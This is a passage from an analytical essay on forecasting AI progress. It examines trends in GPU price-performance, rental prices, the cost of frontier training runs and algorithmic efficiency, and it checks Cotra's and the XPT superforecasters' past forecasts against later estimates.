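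Epoch AI's bit-operation measure largely avoids the problem, since an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. It may therefore understate the gain to a developer who can train just as well with 8-bit numbers. A forecaster who adds that gain to the price trend has to check that the estimate of algorithmic progress doesn't already include it.

All of these figures are also theoretical maximums, which can be easy to miss. Our World in Data described the speeds in its chart as results from AI benchmark tests in October 2025, but by February 2026 it called them theoretical peaks. Chips run slower in practice because they can sustain their advertised top clock speed only for a limited time and often have to wait for data.

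The growth rate would be unaffected if chips always reached the same share of their peak, but memory has improved much more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a dollar's worth of hardware can move data, grew by only 7.8% a year, so the price of memory-limited work halved about every nine years. Well-designed training runs are less limited by memory because developers arrange the calculations to reuse data already on the chip.

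Peak speeds can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure includes memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a finished model serves users, so it is a poor guide to training costs. But it shows that chips can improve at very different rates for different kinds of work.

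### Whose price?

Large data-centre chips rarely have an official retail price, since Nvidia sells them to companies that negotiate in bulk. Del Sozzo and colleagues couldn't find launch prices for a third of their GPUs, so they left those out of the per-dollar analysis. Epoch AI estimates what customers paid from reported transactions, executives' statements and order values. It lowers the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but uses one fixed price for each of the other chips, so it misses their later discounts and markups.

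Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, and Epoch AI prices these at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the profit that Nvidia would charge. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 about 4.4 times. These are the right prices for a forecast about Google's own training runs, but an outside developer would pay more. The comparison is also weak evidence of whose engineering is better.

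Removing the TPU v6e and Trainium2 from Epoch AI's quarterly table and refitting the trend gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%, even though the two chips together never took more than 9% of quarterly spending. The halving time lengthens from 1.7 to 2.1 years. The refit is approximate because the table groups Google's older chips with other makers' products, and that combined group remains in the calculation.

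Epoch AI warns that its chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and data centres. In its comparison of leading hardware, it instead divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. The two approaches give the same growth rate only if the prices of the chips and the rest of the server rise at the same rate. They did not in early 2026, when memory prices soared.

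### A halving time of 12 years or one

In Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, a rate at which the price of compute takes about 12 years to halve. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Over ten years, the slow rate would give 1.8 times as much compute per dollar, the fast rate about 1,000 times, and the average rate of 49% a year about 54 times.

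Neither of the shorter windows is a sensible basis for a forecast. During the slow one, most buyers were purchasing the same chip at a slightly falling price. During the fast one, buyers were replacing that chip, which they could do only once. The effect of that replacement seems to have been wearing off by the end of 2025. In the quarterly table, the average improved by only about 2.5% between the third and fourth quarters, or roughly 10% a year.

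Refitting the quarterly table without the H20 also changes the slow window up to mid-2024, giving growth of roughly 14% a year and a halving time of about 5 years instead of 12. Over all 12 quarters, removing the H20 makes little difference.

A long window can also have this problem, but its results depend less on where it starts and ends. A three-year window contains essentially one change of generation, while Del Sozzo and colleagues' 18-year window contains about ten, so the timing of any one change matters much less. A useful rule is to measure from one point in the product cycle to the same point in a later one, for instance from the quarter when one generation reaches half of all spending to the quarter when the next one does.

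The estimate also depends on how the trend line is drawn. Epoch AI's fitted trend gives 49% a year, while a line from the first quarter to the last gives 40%. Several slow quarters at the start and several strong ones near the end make the fitted trend steeper.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Epoch AI calculated its interval of 36% to 66% by bootstrap resampling, which involves drawing many random samples from the existing data, refitting the trend to each one and recording how much the results vary. Every sample uses the same prices, performance measure and three-year period, so the interval doesn't reflect how the estimate would change with different ones. The 12 quarters also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because the same few chips dominate many quarters in a row.

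More data can make an interval narrower but less relevant. The 2022 study has the tightest interval of those above, 2.24 to 2.72 years, largely because it includes 470 GPUs. But AI researchers commonly used only 26 of them, and for those the interval was 1.54 to 3.13 years. The wider interval better reflects the study's uncertainty about AI hardware. The 2022 intervals are also for 95% confidence and the 2026 ones for 90%, which makes the newer ones look somewhat tighter than they would at 95%.

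A better test is to change one choice at a time and record how much the result changes. Removing two in-house chips changed the sales-weighted rate by nine percentage points, and switching from 16-bit to 32-bit precision changed Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate by ten. If an estimate changes that much, the forecaster's uncertainty should be at least as wide as the range of results that reasonable choices produce, even if each result has a narrow interval.

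### Renters paid more in 2026

Rental prices may not follow the hardware trend because they also depend on how many customers are competing for the chips. An H100 bought for $26,000 and used continuously for three years costs about $1 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year rental contract cost $1.70 an hour at its lowest, in October 2025. The difference pays for the rest of the server, electricity, the building and the owner's profit, which can change quickly.

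According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of one-year H100 contracts fell from $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoints of those ranges give a halving time of about 3 years. By April 2026, the range had risen to $2.10 to $2.70, and including those six months lengthens the halving time to almost 9 years.

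Demand for AI services and a shortage of memory both contributed to the reversal. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the components. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and covers only the chips, so it doesn't capture these changes.

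Prices continued to rise later in the year, but estimates of the increase differ. Digital Citizen (2026) reported in August that the price of renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen from slightly under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80. In the autumn, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put the B200's increase since January at 120% and the H100's at 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The later date may explain some of the gap, but the two sources probably also tracked different kinds of contract.

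Advertised prices also make it harder to tell what compute costs. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that mid-October transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53. The cloud company Nebius was charging $4.50 for short-term use, after a 17% increase from 1 October reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). SemiAnalysis explains that cloud companies often leave their advertised prices unchanged for months and then adjust them all at once, so these prices lag behind the contracts most customers sign.

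Customers could also rent newer chips, so the price of a single ageing chip doesn't represent the whole market. In early 2023 the newest option was an H100 at about $3 an hour. In August 2026 a B200 cost about $5.65 an hour and had roughly 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed. Assuming similar contracts, a dollar spent on rental therefore bought only about 20% more compute than in early 2023. If compute per dollar had grown at Epoch AI's rate of 45% a year, before adjusting for inflation, that dollar would have bought about 3.5 times as much. If the B200's price really rose by 120%, the dollar bought less compute than in 2023.

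Market rental prices have therefore not followed the hardware trend. The largest AI developers are better protected. SemiAnalysis notes that they tend to sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of GPUs, while one-year contracts mostly serve smaller customers and overflow demand. Since compute-based forecasts concern the largest training run, the one-year price probably exaggerates how much the shortage raised that run's cost, although long contracts protect a developer only until it needs more chips.

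### Compute is not the same as AI output

Customers usually pay for AI by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. That is 0.7 to 1 OOM a year, at least four times the rate of the fastest hardware trend above.

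The two rates measure changes in different prices, one for a model's answers and the other for compute. A developer can lower the price of an answer by using a smaller model or a more efficient algorithm, or by accepting less profit, even if its chips cost the same as before. The paper attributes the fall in answer prices to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. Anyone who used that rate for the price of compute would count algorithmic progress twice, since compute-based forecasting models include it as a separate input.

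The price of reaching a fixed test score also reflects the cost of running finished models, not of training new ones. It can fall while users spend more, because they move on to better models that generate far more text per answer. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from more expensive models. GPU rents can therefore rise while the price of the same quality of answer falls, and in 2026 a forecaster could find evidence of either rising or falling prices by choosing which of the two to cite.

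### Matching the estimate to the input

Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit estimate is the most suitable for the long-run growth rate of training compute per dollar. It covers the kind of chip most developers use, a number format they train in and many product generations, and its halving time is about 2 years with or without adjustment for inflation. A halving time of 2.5 years is a reasonable slower case, since the 32-bit trend and Epoch AI's broader samples both support it. A forecaster who expects no further gain as large as the one from tensor cores should consider 3 years or more.

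Epoch AI's sales-weighted series is better for estimating how much compute the whole industry is buying, because it reflects what customers chose and when they received it. Its rate of 49% a year is less useful as a long-range trend. For the next year or two, a forecaster should look at which chip generation is replacing which, rather than extend either half of the series.

The starting price in a forecast should match how the developer gets its compute. Epoch AI's average for late 2025 works out to about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, if a buyer uses the chips for three years at half their peak 16-bit speed and pays nothing for servers or electricity. An H100 rented at $2.74 an hour and used at the same intensity gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁷, a sixth as much. If hardware prices halve every two years, they would take about five years to fall by that much. The right basis for a developer that owns its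 chips is the purchase price plus the cost of servers, buildings and power, while for one that rents, it is the price in an actual contract of the length the developer would sign.

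## Which estimate of growth in training spending is most reliable?

The best-documented estimate is that the cost of the largest training runs grew by about 0.38 OOM a year (a factor of 2.4) between late 2015 and the end of 2023. That rate is about three times Cotra's and ten times the one implied by the superforecasters' medians. Evidence for later years is weaker because the leading developers now publish much less about how they train their models.

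### Reconstructing the cost of a run

Developers rarely announce what a training run cost. Researchers reconstruct it by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, which gives chip-hours, and then by the cost of one chip-hour. If a developer reveals neither the number of chips nor the time, researchers can start from an estimate of the computation:

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × 3,600)

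Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied this formula to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for most training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, they gave 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The appendix range would make reinforcement learning two to five times as expensive as the main-text range would.

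Utilisation matters just as much for the largest runs. Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Renting H100 chips at $2 an hour each for that much computation would cost about $800 million at 35% utilisation and $560 million at 50%. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost at around $500 million.

Researchers have two ways to price a chip-hour. They can use the rental price, or they can assume that the developer bought the hardware and charge the run only for the value the hardware lost while the run lasted. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, prefer this amortised cost. They assume that hardware loses value at 0.14 OOM a year, the rate at which newer chips improve on it:

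amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 converted to a natural logarithm. If a chip with its share of the server and network is worth $50,000 when training begins, a year of use costs about $16,000, or $1.84 an hour. The value has to include the server and network because they account for much of the cost. In the average training run that Cottier and colleagues analyzed, the AI chips made up 44% of the total cost, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

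Rental prices give costs about twice as high on average as amortised costs, because they include the cloud company's profit and because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. The growth rates barely differ, at 2.5-fold a year with rental prices and 2.4-fold with amortised costs. A forecaster can therefore trust the growth rate more than the estimated cost of any one run. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Even doubling every cost would bring that date forward by only about nine months.

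For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP. Some of the evidence about the chips came from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $400 million. The three low values give $130 million and the three high values give $1.2 billion, but all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so if the errors are independent, the equivalent range for the total cost is about $200 million to $750 million.

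### Why the measured rates differ

Epoch AI's researchers have estimated spending growth several times, with results from 1.6-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Besides the 2023 and 2024 studies, the estimates include one from Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, and the current figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026.

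| Estimate | Sample | Growth a year | OOM a year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 124 systems, 2009–2022 | 3.1-fold | 0.49 (0.37–0.56) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 25 large systems, 2015–2022 | 1.6-fold | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024, amortised | 41 frontier models, 2015–2023 | 2.4-fold | 0.38 (0.29–0.47) |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024, amortised | 22 of these, without Google's chips | 3.0-fold | 0.47 (0.37–0.57) |
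| Cottier and colleagues, 2024, rental | 36 frontier models, 2015–2023 | 2.5-fold | 0.40 (0.32–0.48) |
| Cottier and Rahman, 2024 | Largest models | 2.8-fold | 0.45 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier models | 3.5-fold | 0.54 |

The rate of 0.49 comes from Ben Cottier's 2023 study for Epoch AI and describes notable systems in general, most of them far from the frontier. On one version of his trend line, a typical system cost two cents to train in 2009 and $80,000 in 2022. Compute-based models need the cost of the largest run, so this rate is the wrong input for them, even though it has the largest sample.

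Cottier's rate of 0.2 covers large systems, but a few high outliers early in the period pull it down. He selected systems that used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, and some of the most extreme were early ones, notably the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Cottier pointed out that the gap between his two rates could not last, because typical systems would soon become more expensive than large ones. On his trend lines, that would happen in about three and a half years.

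The Direct Approach model uses a similarly low rate. Hadshar gives its spending input as growth of 34% to 91% a year, which is 0.13–0.28 OOM a year, centred on about 0.2. Cottier also used 0.2 for his own forecast from 2025 onwards, partly because he expected growth to slow. The rate is too low for past growth, although it could still prove right for future growth.

In the 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues selected models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. This sample starts in the same month as the one used to estimate the rate of 0.2 but ends 18 months later, so it includes GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the two most expensive models to train in the study. The researchers also looked up prices for the hardware each developer had used, whereas Cottier had earlier relied mostly on a general price trend.

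The weakest part of the 2024 study is its price for Google's TPU chips, which Google rents out but does not sell. Cottier and colleagues estimated that each generation cost about $2,200 to $2,700 a chip to make, and that a comparable GPU sold for about $10,000 to $12,000. They used a kind of average of the two, a little over $5,000. Removing the models trained on TPUs raised estimated growth from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold a year, a bigger change than the choice of pricing method made. The smaller sample has more reliable prices but leaves out one of the biggest spenders.

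The 2.4-fold estimate is more reliable than Epoch AI's newest figure of 3.5-fold because its sample, prices and alternative calculations are public. Epoch AI gives no interval for the newer figure, which is close to the 3.4 obtained by dividing annual growth in training compute (5-fold) by annual growth in chip performance per dollar (1.49-fold), both from the same dashboard. The newer figure may therefore rest on much the same evidence as the compute trend and should not count as separate confirmation. It is still a reason to think that the 2.4-fold estimate may be too low.

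### Longer runs already raise the cost

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, larger clusters of chips have contributed the most.

Training spending already reflects run length, because a run that lasts twice as long uses twice as many chip-hours and so costs twice as much. Adding run length to the model as another input, next to prices and spending, would therefore count it twice. In the dashboard's figures, spending grows 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, they give 5.2-fold growth, which already accounts for the 5-fold growth in compute. Multiplying by another 1.4 for run length would give 7.3-fold growth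 a year, and after five years the projected compute would be more than five times too high.

A forecaster who uses the purchase price of the cluster as the spending input does have to add run length, because a developer pays that price once, however long the run lasts. Cottier and colleagues find that the purchase price of the hardware used for frontier runs grew 2.5-fold a year. This is almost the same rate as for the amortised cost, which already includes run length, so the two are easy to confuse.

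The length of training runs also affects how a forecaster should extend the trend. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If spending has been growing 3.5-fold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth will fall to 2.5-fold a year once runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

### Cotra's anchors

For spending after 2025, Cotra estimated how much her hypothetical company could raise after a $1 billion training run, rather than extending a measured trend. The passages that Hadshar collected show Cotra's reasoning. In late 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Amazon and Facebook each had more than $50 billion. Cotra thought such a company could also borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that by 2040 it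 could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project.

The final training run would take only part of that money. Cotra guessed that the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the final run. She therefore estimated that $100 billion would be spent on computation in 2040. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, which she rounded to about two years.

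Large errors in the 2040 figure have a fairly small effect on the estimated growth rate. A figure of $50 billion gives a doubling time of 2.7 years and one of $500 billion gives 1.7 years, so a tenfold increase raises the growth rate only from 0.11 to 0.18 OOM a year. The share of spending that goes to the final training run matters about as much. If a $300 billion project spent only a tenth of its budget on that run, the 2040 figure would be $30 billion and the doubling time 3.1 years.

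A bigger problem is that two endpoints don't show when the growth between them happens. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year, it would go from $1 billion to $100 billion in a little over five years instead of 15. Cotra would then have been right about how much a company could spend, but a decade off on the timing. Cash and borrowing capacity are good evidence of how far spending could rise, but they don't tell us much about the next few years.

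### The superforecasters' multipliers

Many superforecasters applied modest multipliers to current costs, so the group's medians imply less than ninefold growth in training spending between 2024 and 2050. At the rate Cottier and colleagues measured, that much growth would take two and a half years. The experts expected little more growth than the superforecasters. Hadshar's comparison with the Direct Approach model gives a range of 5.7% to 19.5% a year for the experts and 6.4% to 11% for the superforecasters.

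The forecasters had reasons to expect so little growth. One team observed that AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had cost roughly the same to train. Another calculated that the largest training run of 2021 would have had to cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion to stay on an earlier trend, while GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The forecasters were right that the earlier trend had broken, but a comparison that begins with AlphaZero is flawed, like Cottier's rate of 0.2, because it starts from an early outlier. OpenAI published GPT-4, with an amortised cost of about $40 million, less than five months after the tournament closed.

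Other forecasters expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold spending down. Historical data weaken the argument about chips, since chip prices fell throughout the period in which the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year. Developers used the cheaper compute to train larger models and kept raising their budgets. The argument about algorithms has more support. One forecaster suggested that a new research approach might make training much cheaper, and OpenAI later did something like this with GPT-5.

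A minority of XPT forecasters expected spending to rise quickly. Some followed Cotra in expecting it to approach what the largest companies could afford, while others pointed to competition between rich companies or a possible government project. The median does not show this split. Most of the low forecasts relied on the belief that costs had stopped rising in 2022, so the XPT rate is the least reliable of those considered here for the years up to 2030. The forecasters' arguments about limits and falling costs deserve more weight for 2050, but they support slower growth in general, not a doubling time of 8.4 years.

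### One run, a year of research and a data centre

News reports often give figures for AI spending that are ten or more times the cost of a single training run. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute for research and development and another $1.8 billion on running finished models for users. The final training run for GPT-4.5 cost about $0.4 billion, or 8% of the research and development compute spending and 6% of the total.

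The $5 billion is uncertain. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion.

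According to Denain and Wu, the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released accounted for 9.6% of its research and development compute. The share was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both of which disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute used to develop a model was 1.2 to 4 times the compute used in its final run. The newer evidence suggests a higher multiple, although a company's research budget also covers work for later models.

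Total research spending shows how much bigger a developer could make a single run. If OpenAI had put half of its 2024 research and development compute into one run, that run would have cost $2.5 billion, about six times as much as GPT-4.5's. That would equal two years of growth at the measured rate, without a larger budget. But the total doesn't show whether the developer will do this. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. If its final runs took a tenth of that, they cost about $0.4 billion in total.

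Capital spending is an even less direct measure of training spending. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million, 20 times the amortised cost of the run, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work before and afterwards. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capital cost of $35 billion and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Using all of it for four months would cost about $4 billion at $2 per H100-hour. The capital cost is therefore evidence that a $4 billion training run is physically possible, but not that anyone has carried one out.

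The large technology firms' capital spending in 2026 has the same limitation on a larger scale. Much of it pays for computers that will serve users or cloud customers, and some pays for buildings that will open later, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Rising capital spending makes larger training runs possible around 2028, and a sharp fall would suggest that growth in training costs was about to slow. Using the firms' total as the cost of the largest run would wrongly bring the forecast date forward by years.

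### What GPT-5 changed

OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI. Each earlier numbered version of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, as into the later stage called post-training. In late 2024 they found ways to make post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could, with the new methods, perform equally well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

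OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments. OpenAI's total projected spending on research and development compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the cost of its flagship model's final training run fell.

The most expensive run sets the spending record, so GPT-5 does not lower it, but GPT-5 weakens the assumption that the most expensive run produces the most capable model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5-fold a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary and predicted that OpenAI would use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5, because developers would soon scale up post-training until it cost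 as much as pre-training.

Deciding which costs belong to a training run has also become harder. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a small one, and there is no agreement on whether the small model's cost should then include part of the large one's. Two researchers with the same information could therefore give very different figures.

### Fewer runs to measure

No public estimate has confirmed Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The listing may be out of date, since the same summary named a data centre less than half the size of the largest one on Epoch AI's trends dashboard. Outsiders also have less and less information. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training time, dataset size or number of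 parameters of several of their most resource-intensive systems. The United Nations University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

The few costs available suggest that growth continued at about the measured rate until early 2025. If renting the chips for GPT-4 would have cost twice the amortised figure, as it did for the average model, the run cost $80 million in 2023 prices. An increase from $80 million to $400 million for GPT-4.5 is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. After mid-2025, the growth rate depends on runs that outsiders can't see. If no developer had exceeded Grok 4's $500 million by September 2026, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 1.7-fold a year. Larger research budgets and data centres make it more likely that one has, but we can't tell from them by how much.

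A reasonable central value for the growth rate in the mid-2020s is still 0.38 OOM a year. The range should be wider than the published interval of 0.29 to 0.47, because that interval covers only models released by the end of 2023. The slow case of 1.7-fold growth a year and Epoch AI's newest figure of 3.5-fold give a range of 0.23 to 0.54 OOM a year.

Stock-market filings may provide better data, and Denain and Wu hope to repeat their analysis if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. But the filings by MiniMax and Z.ai gave total research spending, and Denain and Wu could work out the cost of the final runs only because both companies had published most of their models. If a developer keeps its models closed, a filing would reduce the uncertainty about its total research spending, but the cost of its largest run would still be a guess.

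## Whose past forecasts of these inputs were closer?

Cotra was closer than the XPT superforecasters on the cost of the largest training run. The superforecasters were closer on algorithmic progress, although both expected algorithms to improve far more slowly than they have. Which forecast of the price of compute was closer depends on whether the price covers only the chips or everything a training run needs. Only the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 can be checked so far, so the long-range growth rates have been tested over a very short period.

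### The values for 2024 and 2025

When Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates in 2023, actual values had already passed the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024. Cotra's revised price forecast was therefore bound to be more accurate than theirs. It was still unclear whose spending forecast would be closer, because the highest spending so far, about $50 million for GPT-4, was far below Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025.

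Better evidence now exists for both dates. Epoch AI's sales-weighted chip series gives roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for the end of 2024, on the same assumptions that give 4 × 10¹⁸ for late 2025. The 2024 figure is lower than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for 2023, probably because the series averages over all the chips customers bought, while the earlier estimate describes the best value on the market.

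For the largest run, *Slowdown After 2028* dates the pretraining of GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 to 2024 and estimates that each may have used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that compute costs about $420 million, close to the $400 million that Epoch AI's evidence on chips and training time implies for GPT-4.5. The XPT rules included unreleased models, so GPT-4.5 counts towards 2024 even though OpenAI released it in 2025. The largest known run of 2025 is Grok 4's, at about $500 million.

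| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025, Cotra's 2020 version | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 10 times too low |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025, Cotra's 2022 version | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | about right |
| FLOP per dollar in 2024, superforecasters | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 times too low |
| Largest run in 2025, Cotra | $1 billion | $500 million | 2 times too high |
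| Largest run in 2024, superforecasters | $35 million | $400 million | 11 times too low |

In 2020 dollars, which Cotra used for her spending forecast, Grok 4 cost about $400 million, so her figure was 2.5 times too high. Her conservative figure of $300 million was closer. Her forecasts for earlier years also seem too high. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020. Her dates could still be right if a developer secretly trained a model that cost several times more, but no evidence of such a run has appeared.

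GPT-4's cost alone would not have proved the superforecasters wrong. Its amortised cost was about $40 million, barely above their median, and it is clearly out of range only at its rental price of about $80 million. The 2024 runs are much stronger evidence that the superforecasters' figure was too low. Metaculus resolved one year of *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years* at $178 million, which is less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5 but five times the superforecasters' figure.

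### Chips alone, or the whole run?

The near-perfect score for Cotra's revised price is based on chip costs alone, but her model requires a price that also includes servers, networking and electricity. Dividing a training run's compute by its cost gives that price, which is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for GPT-4.5 and 10¹⁸ for Grok 4.

By this measure, the superforecasters' forecast of 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024 is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because they were forecasting a chip's retail price and many of them used outdated data. Cotra's original figure for 2025 is 2.5 times too low, and her revision is nearly 4 times too high.

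Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes roughly what a renter pays. If a developer that owns its chips pays half as much, Grok 4's figure rises to 2 × 10¹⁸. Cotra's original forecast is then 5 times too low, and her revised forecast is about 2 times too high. Her 2022 revision therefore made the forecast more accurate if the largest developers pay roughly the amortised cost, but slightly less accurate if they pay roughly rental prices.

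Comparing total compute avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing a price. Cotra's 2020 inputs imply that the largest run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Her budget and her price for compute were both too high, and the two errors offset each other. In 2022 she corrected the price but kept the $1 billion budget, which raises the implied run to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times what Grok 4 used.

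The superforecasters' two medians for 2024 multiply to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twelfth of what GPT-4.5 used. That is close to the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament.

### How the algorithmic input went wrong

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, retrained each until it matched AlexNet, and recorded the compute it needed. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. Cotra also noted that the running time of solvers for a class of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. She took halving times of 13 to 36 months from a colleague's summary of a 2013 review of progress in six fields.

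She then lengthened the halving time because a more general task might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the resulting forecast at about 30% a year (0.11 OOM), compared with about 200% a year (0.48 OOM) in Epoch AI's data.

The ImageNet trend itself was 0.23 OOM a year, so about two-thirds of the shortfall came from the study and the other third from Cotra's adjustment. She doubled the study's halving time from 16 months to about 32, which means progress of 30% a year. Halving it instead would have given eight months, which is Epoch AI's current estimate. She wrote that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust in that direction.

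Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn, of the research organisation Apollo Research, with correctly guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, although Hobbhahn had two more years of data. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained more generally that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, though he did not mind her admitting how little time she had spent on the question.

The superforecasters expected a halving time of 1.6 years, or 0.19 OOM a year. Hadshar cites a December 2022 Epoch AI estimate of 0.75 years, or 0.40 OOM a year. The superforecasters' rate was about half that, but closer than Cotra's.

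### Is 200% a year right?

The figure appears to have strong support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* estimated about threefold, after limiting its sample to open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

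The essay then argues that these numbers agree by coincidence. Epoch AI and Amodei described training, while *The Price of Progress* starts from what customers pay to run finished models, so its estimate does not confirm the other two.

Some much higher estimates concern "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts this at possibly 60-fold a year. One respondent to that estimate found a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score plausible, if slightly high. The respondent thought that range overstated catch-up progress in algorithms, but that threefold was too low. Estimates from pretraining alone miss the gains from post-training and from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one.

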